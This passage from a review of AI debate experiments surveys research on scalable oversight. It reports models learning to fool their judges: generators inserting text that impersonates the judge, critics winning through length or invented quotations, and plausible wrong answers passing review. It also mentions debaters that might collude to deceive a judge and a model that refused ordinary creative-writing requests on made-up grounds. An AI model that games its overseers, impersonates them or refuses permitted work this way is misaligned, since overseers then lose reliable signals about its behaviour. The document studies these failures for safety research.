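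The researchers wrote one plain debate for each of four stories, then made 64 altered versions in which one side used one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which relies on information the judge has already seen to shape later judgements
- logical fallacies, such as misrepresenting the opponent's position
- jargon that sounds expert but adds nothing
- greater length

Half of the altered versions gave the technique to the side accusing the culprit and half to the side accusing the innocent suspect. This separates the effect of the technique from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate, and the researchers fitted this model to their choices:

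P(judge chooses side A) = σ(α + β*X*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

*X* is +1 if side A uses the technique, −1 if side B does and 0 if neither does. The shift towards the side with the technique is half the difference between σ(α + β) and σ(α − β). It was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If judges would otherwise split evenly, the side using the technique gets 58.6% of the votes.

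The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant by itself, so the evidence supports only an effect of the techniques taken together. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge who was swayed by them isn't necessarily biased.

Liu and colleagues also screened the altered debates with six model judges. They kept a version only if at least one judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and ordinary lapses in argument may have less effect. The screening matters less if the result is taken as a warning about training, since training with a model judge would also favour whatever persuades that judge.

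A more serious limitation for conclusions about debate is that the opponent never got to respond to the technique. The researchers altered one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or explain jargon. There was also no consultancy condition, so the experiment can't show whether an opponent makes this kind of rhetoric more or less effective. Participants who correctly identified the side using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This may mean that awareness helps, but people may also notice tricks more readily on a side they already doubt.

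Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This large difference could come from the speaking order or from the stories themselves, because that side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. The two figures imply that judges were right only about half the time overall, so the shift of 8.6 points was measured on cases that people could hardly decide. It might be smaller where the evidence is clearer.

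### Arguable answers

Some questions in these experiments had no clear right answer. When Parrish and colleagues reread the arguments from their study, they found some questions, such as ones about a story's mood, where both answers could be correct and both sides were about equally convincing. In the 2023 experiment, the debaters rated the official answer completely arguable 10% of the time and wrong another 3%. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that even a perfect judge would match the official answers only about 92.5% of the time.

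They dealt with this by telling judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. On an arguable question, the debaters then argued partly about what the writer had in mind. When someone asks an AI system a real question, no answer has been marked as correct in advance. Michael and colleagues point out that the debaters would have to find out or guess what an ambiguous question means to the person asking it. A debater could also persuade the judge to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

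## Debate experiments with model judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with a language model that is weaker than the debaters. This difference in ability stands in for the gap between people and a future AI system. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgements in their final test. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million calls to language models to compare debate with other methods on nine tasks.

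### What a weaker model leaves out

A model judge may lose track of an argument that most people could follow, or already know facts that few people know. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a key uncertainty was whether people could follow and accurately judge the arguments of a superhuman AI, and no experiment with model judges can settle that. They also suspected that judging a debate was an unfamiliar task for their models, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues again acknowledge important differences between their set-up and one in which people oversee a superhuman system.

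Carro and colleagues tested human and model judges on the same topics. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, arguing about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Among model judges given no instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant improvement, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which wasn't quite significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about chance level.

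People had more room to improve because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, while the larger models already knew most of the answers. That doesn't explain Gemma's result, because Gemma started well ahead of the people and finished behind them. So a null result with a small model judge and a good result with a strong one are both weak evidence about whether debate would work with people.

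### Pixels from a hidden digit

In their original 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a model judge, a small image classifier that saw only a few bright pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player named the true digit and a liar named a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The honest player won for 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels instead of six, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time and the honest player won 85.2% of the time.

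These figures overstate the benefit, because the judge chose among ten digits when it worked alone but between only two in the debate. In another version, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so the judge again had ten options. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which is still 15 and 11.5 percentage points higher than the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

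The players were also unrealistically good, because they were search programs that could consult the judge itself and explored 10,000 possible continuations before each move. Even so, the liar often succeeded by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably the cause, because an honest player could reveal only bright pixels and so couldn't refute an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

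### Debate against answering alone

In both the digit game and the QuALITY experiments, the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate would still help when the debaters lacked this advantage. In three of their nine tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

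Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy across all the tasks. That is a low bar, as the researchers acknowledge, since the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time. It is harder for debate to beat a judge who simply answers the question without help:

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden from the judge | Debate against answering alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
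|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The image questions showed no significant difference either. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters, so GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges. Debate helped those two a little or not at all when nothing was hidden from them. On questions that came with an article, every judge did best by reading it directly.

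The researchers also tested cases where the model argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway. In open consultancy, judges tended to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where the model faced an opponent, they were much better at noticing its wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so losing one percentage point of judge accuracy on right choices cancels a gain of about five points on wrong ones. Overall accuracy with the strongest judge was roughly the same in both formats, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

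One round of debate worked about as well as three, and picking the most persuasive of four drafts didn't help. Kenton and colleagues considered both results mildly discouraging for debate as a training method, because picking the best draft is a rough substitute for training, and trained debaters would need later rounds to attack each other's arguments. More capable debaters made verdicts more accurate, but mainly when the article was hidden from the judge.

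### Larger gaps and the reward for honesty

All these judges were only moderately weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what would happen with larger gaps. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and gave it separate ratings as a judge and as a debater. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern, while on a fourth neither rating changed much with general ability.

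They then used these trends to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time. When the final model was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, the estimated success rate with the best number of steps was 51.7% for debate. It was between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games, such as finding malicious code that a model has hidden in a program. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

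Debate did far better than the alternatives, but a method that fails about half the time is no basis for trusting a much stronger system. The 51.7% figure is also an extrapolation from fitted curves, since nobody built the chain. It rests on the assumption that the debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

A judge can also be accurate for reasons unrelated to oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge that believes whatever a model tells it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate even though it would reward the model as much for lying as for telling the truth.

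They propose measuring the advantage of honesty directly, with what they call the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*₁ − log *p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*₀ is the probability it gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₀ is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

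Their experiment used squared errors instead of logarithms, which reduces the formula to 2(*p*₁ − *p*₀). When models argue for each answer equally often, the judge's average probability for the right answer is ½ + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/2, so this version ranks methods in the same order as that average. The new measure matters more when models choose their own answers, because the average then gives a judge credit for the models' honesty.

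The experiment was small, with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. Honesty had the largest advantage under debate, of the methods tested. It had a smaller advantage under consultancy than when the judge answered alone, possibly because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Calculating the score requires an answer key and models that, when asked to lie, do so much as a dishonest model would.

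### A critic that can agree

Elasky and colleagues found much larger gains than the 2024 study did on tasks where the judge can see everything. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. After two rounds of speeches, the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning about grid patterns. The proposer and critic were always the same model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same developer.

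They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. For correct solutions, F1 is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FP* the number of wrong ones it accepts and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. The same formula gives an F1 for wrong solutions, with acceptance and rejection swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 608 of 1,000 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 1,000. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

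The first version of the study covered five pairings. In a June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three on mathematics. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
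| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
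| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate improved on consultancy in three of the original five pairings, raising macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16. The gain for the larger Qwen pair on code fell to 0.07 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. In all three pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more correct ones. Adding rebuttals to a single critique changed almost nothing.

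Elasky and colleagues find that a gain requires the critic to be better at recognising correct solutions than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic had almost no such advantage. The debaters in every pairing were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough.

The other condition is that the judge checks the critique instead of trusting it. The researchers reviewed transcripts to see whether judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the three successful pairings, the judges did so in at least 91% of their correct debate verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts, where it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

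The evidence for this second condition is weaker. Both conditions held in three pairings and failed in two, so the experiment can't separate their effects from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability. The checking rates above also cover only correct verdicts, although the researchers reviewed transcripts with wrong verdicts too. In the later update, the larger Qwen judge's recall, meaning the share of cases it labels correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because the problems critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues themselves conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from judges accepting what a better-informed critic says without checking it.

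Debate helped less on maths than the comparison with consultancy suggests. For the gpt-oss pair, debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but only because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse. The judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The larger Qwen pair still gained about 5 points over seeing the solution alone. On code and logic, the three successful pairings gained 15 to 19 points over that same baseline, which is much stronger evidence that the critic helped.

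One commenter on the update worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because consultancy leads judges to accept more solutions and the metric penalises lopsided verdicts. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose significantly in all five of the pairings that had improved, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. The same commenter objected that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accept that the format isn't adversarial. Their results support giving a weak judge a second opinion from a stronger model, but provide much less evidence about whether the judge would reach the right answer if a debater were trying to deceive it.

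### Models that settle their own disagreements

*Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of debates in which the two sides argue freely. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a more radical change by no longer asking the models to win. It borrows from human mediation, where a third party helps two people reach agreement instead of ruling for one of them.

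The experiments start with two different models that have independently given different answers to the same question. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. It then either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. This continues until the models agree or have taken five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question. In the debate used for comparison, both models have to keep defending their original answers.

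The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, on which exactly one of the two models had been right. Averaged over two pairs of models and two weak judges, the judge's accuracy was:

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent explanations, no interaction | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

One of the two answers was always right, so choosing at random would have scored 50%. Debate therefore gave these judges no useful help in choosing between the two models. Disagreement resolution did better, but always trusting the model that was right more often would have scored 64.6%. The improvement over independent explanations also came entirely from one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judges were right 56.5% of the time after disagreement resolution and 59.3% after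 reading two independent explanations.

The method helped most when the judge was weakest, and with stronger judges debate was slightly better. This makes sense because the two models effectively decide the question. As judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are generally trying to find the right answer, and say that if one were dishonest, their method would be about as vulnerable as debate. But detecting dishonesty is one of the main reasons for oversight.

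Jiang and colleagues count agreement as a success only if both models end with the right answer, which they call a truth consensus. If both end with the wrong answer, they call it an agreement trap. If the models still disagree after the last turn, the result is a disagreement collapse. The researchers needed the answer key to tell the first two outcomes apart and to select questions on which one model was right.

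The questions they describe as "genuinely contested" each had an official answer, and only the models contested them. On a question where informed people still disagree after hearing all the arguments, two models might agree because one found a better argument or because one simply gave way. Even on these questions with official answers, the models agreed in at least 96% of cases on every dataset, and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, more than a third of the agreements must have been wrong. Without the official answers, a developer would see only that the models had agreed and that the judge had accepted their answer.

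## Training experiments with debate and model judges

Training pushes a model towards whatever its judge accepts, so the judge's accuracy measured before training can soon be out of date. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems. One judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, at first accepted 80% of a small model's correct answers and 16% of its wrong ones. After the small model had trained for 100 to 150 steps, the judge accepted 47% of its wrong answers. The judge hadn't changed, and the small model still solved only a third of new problems. Across Wang's experiments, the wrong answers that were accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an incorrect set-up or an arithmetic error.

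### Measuring the damage

To detect judge hacking, researchers keep an answer key hidden from both the model and the judge. If the reward rises while accuracy against the key stays flat or falls, the model is learning to persuade the judge without getting better at the task.

They can also track how well the judge's verdicts match the key. For this, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in their 2026 training study:

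MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *FN* are the correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Here are three invented cases with 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct:

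| | *TP* | *FN* | *FP* | *TN* | Share accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 540 | 60 | 80 | 320 | 62% | 86% | 0.71 |
| The generator fools the judge | 590 | 10 | 360 | 40 | 95% | 63% | 0.19 |
| The critic fools the judge | 60 | 540 | 10 | 390 | 7% | 45% | 0.14 |

In the second case, the judge's 63% accuracy is only three points above what it would score by accepting everything. In the third, the generator's reward has collapsed, so anyone watching only for rising rewards would miss the problem. The judge's MCC falls in both cases, and Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this measure during training. But the MCC could also fall because the model has improved, since its remaining mistakes will be on harder problems, where they are harder to spot. The evidence of hacking is therefore stronger if the model's own accuracy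 falls at the same time.

### How far judges can be pushed

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models judge their own answers to school mathematics problems and trained them to prefer the answers they had accepted. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate wasn't inflated.

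Accuracy was so low because Zhou used an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning. This matters because the model's accuracy, *a*, limits how far the acceptance rate can exceed it:

acceptance rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − *a* × (share of correct answers rejected)

The difference can't be larger than 1 − *a*. When *a* was 0.2, the difference was 0.735, out of a possible 0.8. When the model could reason in writing and was right 84% of the time, the difference was only 0.086. Judge hacking is therefore potentially worst on tasks the model mostly fails.

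The same mistakes also misled other judges. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters that wasn't used in the training accepted 57% of the wrong answers before the training and 77% after. When three judges from different developers all had to agree, they still accepted 55%, up from 44%. A judge told to recompute the answer accepted 72% of wrong answers, while one that had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's accepted 1.2%. But this protects only against mistakes on problems the judge can solve, and developers want scalable oversight for problems it can't.

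Wang trained two small models against eight judges, in 12 pairings. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points, and accuracy fell sharply under the weakest judges. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, accuracy dropped from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept almost everything. Using an answer key instead of a judge in the same training recipe raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges probably caused its lack of progress. The smaller model didn't detectably improve even with the key.

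To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang calculates a fooled fraction:

*h* = (*FPR* − *FPR*₀) / (1 − *FPR*₀)

*FPR* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *FPR*₀ is that share before training. For the judge that went from 16% to 47%, *h* is 0.31 / 0.84, or about 0.37. Judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones before training were fooled less after it (rank correlation −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone was a poor predictor, because judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

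It is less clear what determines how quickly judges are fooled. One theory is that judges take longer to fool when they are further ahead of the model they judge. But in two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. The 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its lead over the model. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the model, and the one smaller judge was about as good at mathematics, so these results provide little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model.

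A model can even learn to game judges that take no part in its training. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using easily computed word-overlap measures in place of the criteria that judges score. The models learned to copy the documents. A judge checking faithfulness to the documents would have rated the copied text highly, but the models' accuracy on medical questions averaged 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the original model.

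### The first gains from debate training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The researchers used the QuALITY stories and hid them from the judge. The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments.

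The debater argued against a copy of itself. At each turn, it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers played both versions out to the end of the debate. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The debater's expected share of wins against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

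After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant seemed to quote less and mostly repeated itself. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o judge (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the trained judge's quirks.

Rebuttals apparently contributed little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% with two consultants shown side by side who had not seen each other's cases, and 68% with a single consultant. One-round debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, worked as well as two-round ones. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. These results don't show whether debate training improves a model's own answers, because the researchers had assigned the answers.

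### A critic in the training loop

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by having the model write its own solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model acted as generator and critic, and the two roles split the reward according to the judge's eight votes. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The Flash-class model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

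Without a critic, the setup was ordinary RLAIF, and the judge's MCC declined steadily during training. The generator learned to insert text that appeared to come from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

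With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer checker.

The reported 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak overstates the certainty of the two-point difference. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It also pools four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and the answer checker had only one run. They consider the lasting accuracy more important, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop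 training at that point.

Some of that stability may have come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A simple filter might also have removed the impersonation, though not the plausible mistakes that Zhou and Wang found. Two other attempts to protect the judge without a critic did worse than no protection. Comparing two solutions at a time led to faster hacking, and making the generator number its steps lowered its peak accuracy.

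A second experiment is better evidence that the debate itself helped. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC held up worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the generator could also rebut the critic. With the rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic but no rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, whose performance had already held up without it.

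They also told the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction with or without a critic, and peak accuracy recovered to about its usual level. This is a mild test, because a model that follows a bad instruction may be much easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

### When the critic takes over

These results depended on keeping the critic's messages short. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's bias towards length and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. They fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits gave similar results. They expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless the players are restricted in some way. However, a word limit can also prevent the critic from explaining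 a subtle mistake.

Even the short critiques disappointed the researchers. Some identified real gaps, while others quibbled over the problem's wording or relied on bold text and emphatic claims. With the weakened judge, the critic regularly invented quotations. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for defeating the generator.

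Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because they would discard its critiques after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. This works as long as the generator's easiest way to withstand the critique is to give a correct answer. If the critic wins whether or not the answer is correct, training gives the generator no incentive to be correct.

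Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which another team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an easier set of mathematics problems. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. So accurate answers don't show that the judge is still working. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of those problems, and they think this is why the other team restricted the model's reasoning. Their own critic also exploited the judge until they limited the length of its output, so the two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest.

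A critic that can recognise correct solutions may still struggle to lead a judge to the right verdict. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps an untrained judge only if it is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key to classify solutions, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the frozen judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change.

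### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated them in 2026 by generating many answers and favouring those that did best with the judge. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. If *n* random draws come from a pool of *N* solutions and the judge's favourite wins, the solution ranked *k*th from the bottom is chosen with probability

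(*k* / *N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1) / *N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% in a single random draw. Raising the number of draws, *n*, imitates stronger training, and the researchers could do this separately for each player.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker open model as the judge, on 28 questions. Without a critic, stronger selection made programming solutions more persuasive but less accurate. On visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced overfitting to the judge on programming and formal proofs. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the model think longer worked better than debate.

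Selecting the strongest critiques made no significant difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, fixed critics worked no better than having no critic. This is possibly because a generator learns to beat a fixed critic only under much more training pressure than choosing among 20 samples provides. Arcadia Alignment also suspects this, and says its method couldn't have detected small benefits from a better critic.

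Selection is also an imperfect substitute for training because it treats each question separately, so it can't show whether a trick learned on one question spreads to others. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that such tricks spread easily. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, learning to satisfy the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

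### Without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because it has an answer key, which they used only to measure the results of debate training. If they repeated the experiment with requests such as the satire of a religion, they could still record the judge's votes and the length of the critiques, and pit earlier and later versions of the players against each other, as they did to check whether each player was still improving. But they couldn't calculate accuracy, the judge's MCC or the share of the gap that debate closes, because these measures require a correct verdict for every answer. If the judge approved 60% of the model's responses before training and 95% after, nobody could tell from those numbers whether the responses had become better or only more persuasive.

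For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. Zhou's results are a reason for caution, since larger judges accepted many of the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues give a stronger reason, since some of their models learned to deceive the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, even though it was much larger than the judges used in training. One of these models, with only 8 billion parameters, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1.

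Liu and colleagues found out why by reading the outputs. The model was refusing requests on invented grounds and then praising its own refusals. Refusing an ordinary creative-writing request this way is plainly a failure. If the request were for the satire, a reader could still notice that the grounds were invented, but informed people would disagree about whether refusing was wrong.

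## Debate experiments with judges who hold opposed beliefs

People judging a debate about an unfamiliar story have no reason to favour either side, but most people have already taken a side on a subject like vaccines. Two studies therefore chose their judges so that about half had a correct general view of the subject and the other half had a false one. Both recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction.

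This is the closest that controlled experiments have come to testing debate on people who disagree. But every claim had an established answer, and the researchers counted any move towards it as an improvement. Two people can agree that cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones and still disagree about whether a school should require masks. Carro and colleagues left out questions without a correct answer because a change of mind on them wouldn't show that anyone's judgement had improved. The earlier *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), by some of the same researchers, used subjective questions but measured how persuasive the debaters were.

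### Mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half thought that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. They judged claims from a set of 121, such as whether pregnant women with the virus are at greater risk of severe illness. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and it could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side. The judges couldn't read these pages but could ask questions. The study collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, with these results:

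| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The abstract reports that accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, and the benefits differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one, mainstream judges kept the right answer in 39.5% of sessions and sceptics in 60.9%. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). The difference between the two groups' benefits isn't significant either (*p* = 0.13), so the study doesn't establish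 that debate helps one group more than the other.

The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges to begin with. Many of the claims, such as whether men produce more antibodies than women, have little to do with whether the virus was man-made. The two groups therefore held opposed general views but didn't necessarily disagree about the claims they were judging.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, where lower is better:

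Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was worse than uninformative after consultancy and slightly better than uninformative after debate. The score after debate was still not good, since someone who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would score 0.21.

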